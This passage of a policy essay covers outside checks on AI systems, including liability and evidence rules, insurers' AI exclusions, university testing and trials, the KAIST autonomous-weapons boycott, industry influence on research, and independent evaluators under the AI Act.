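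The rules on evidence may have the largest effect. Suppose correcting a fault would cost a company €5 million and prevent two deaths, for each of which a court would award €3 million. If families win half of these cases, the company expects to pay €3 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. If better access to evidence lets them win nine in ten, it expects to pay €5.4 million, so correcting the fault is cheaper. Families who never learn that software was involved cannot sue, so liability works poorly without a duty to tell them.

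Liability is a weak limit on weapons. American law generally protects a contractor that built equipment to precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of. A foreign civilian who loses a relative in a strike also has little chance of suing the army.

An insurer can act before anyone is hurt. It could refuse to cover a hospital that has not tested its software on its own patients, much as fire insurers insist on sprinklers. But some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion may persuade a cautious hospital not to use a system, but if a small clinic uses it uninsured, nobody may be able to compensate an injured patient.

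Insurers have good reason to worry when many customers use the same model. If 10,000 clinics each have a one in 1,000 chance of a claim each year, and their faults are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever receive 25. If all the clinics use one model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A government could cover losses above a certain level and require testing in return, but taxpayers would then carry some of the risk that the model's maker created.

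### What universities can find and refuse

Independent academic tests can reveal faults that a maker missed or did not publish, as with Volkswagen's diesels and the sepsis model that Michigan researchers tested. A university can also stage dangerous events that are too rare to wait for on the road. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town, researchers can repeatedly send the same pedestrian in front of different driverless cars. A car company could learn to do well in one mock town, so a licensing authority that relied on such tests would need to keep changing them.

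Universities can stop a medical AI system during a clinical trial on their own patients. An ethics committee can suspend the trial if patients are unexpectedly harmed, and independent monitors can recommend ending it early. That makes a trial one of the safest ways to introduce such a system. Once the system is on general sale, the universities' researchers can only publish their results and hope that a hospital or regulator acts on them.

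Researchers can also refuse to help build weapons. In February 2018 KAIST, a South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit or work with KAIST until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Its president gave that assurance, and the researchers ended their boycott within days. The threat worked because KAIST values its foreign partnerships. But the centre stayed open, and the promise did not bind Hanwha or other universities. A boycott would probably do less to a secret government laboratory, whose staff don't expect to publish or travel freely.

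Testing the most advanced AI models is harder for a university than testing a car. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Few universities could pay for the computers needed to train such a model. Testing a finished model costs far less, but its maker may change it during the study or close the accounts of researchers who try to get round its safeguards.

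Company funding can also weaken outside checks. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. Although this does not show that their results were wrong, a professor who hopes for another grant has a reason to study a rival's product instead of the funder's, or to choose a question that won't hurt the funder. Public funding reduces that pressure, and so does a common fund if the companies paying into it don't choose the researchers.

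The AI Act offers a partial solution, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can fine a company that refuses them access. An academic appointed this way could examine a model that its maker would not otherwise let her study, and the Commission could act on her findings. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified. Universities could train more of them, and could have future doctors and inspectors practise on cases with planted errors. Keeping evaluators in public service would be harder. Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.
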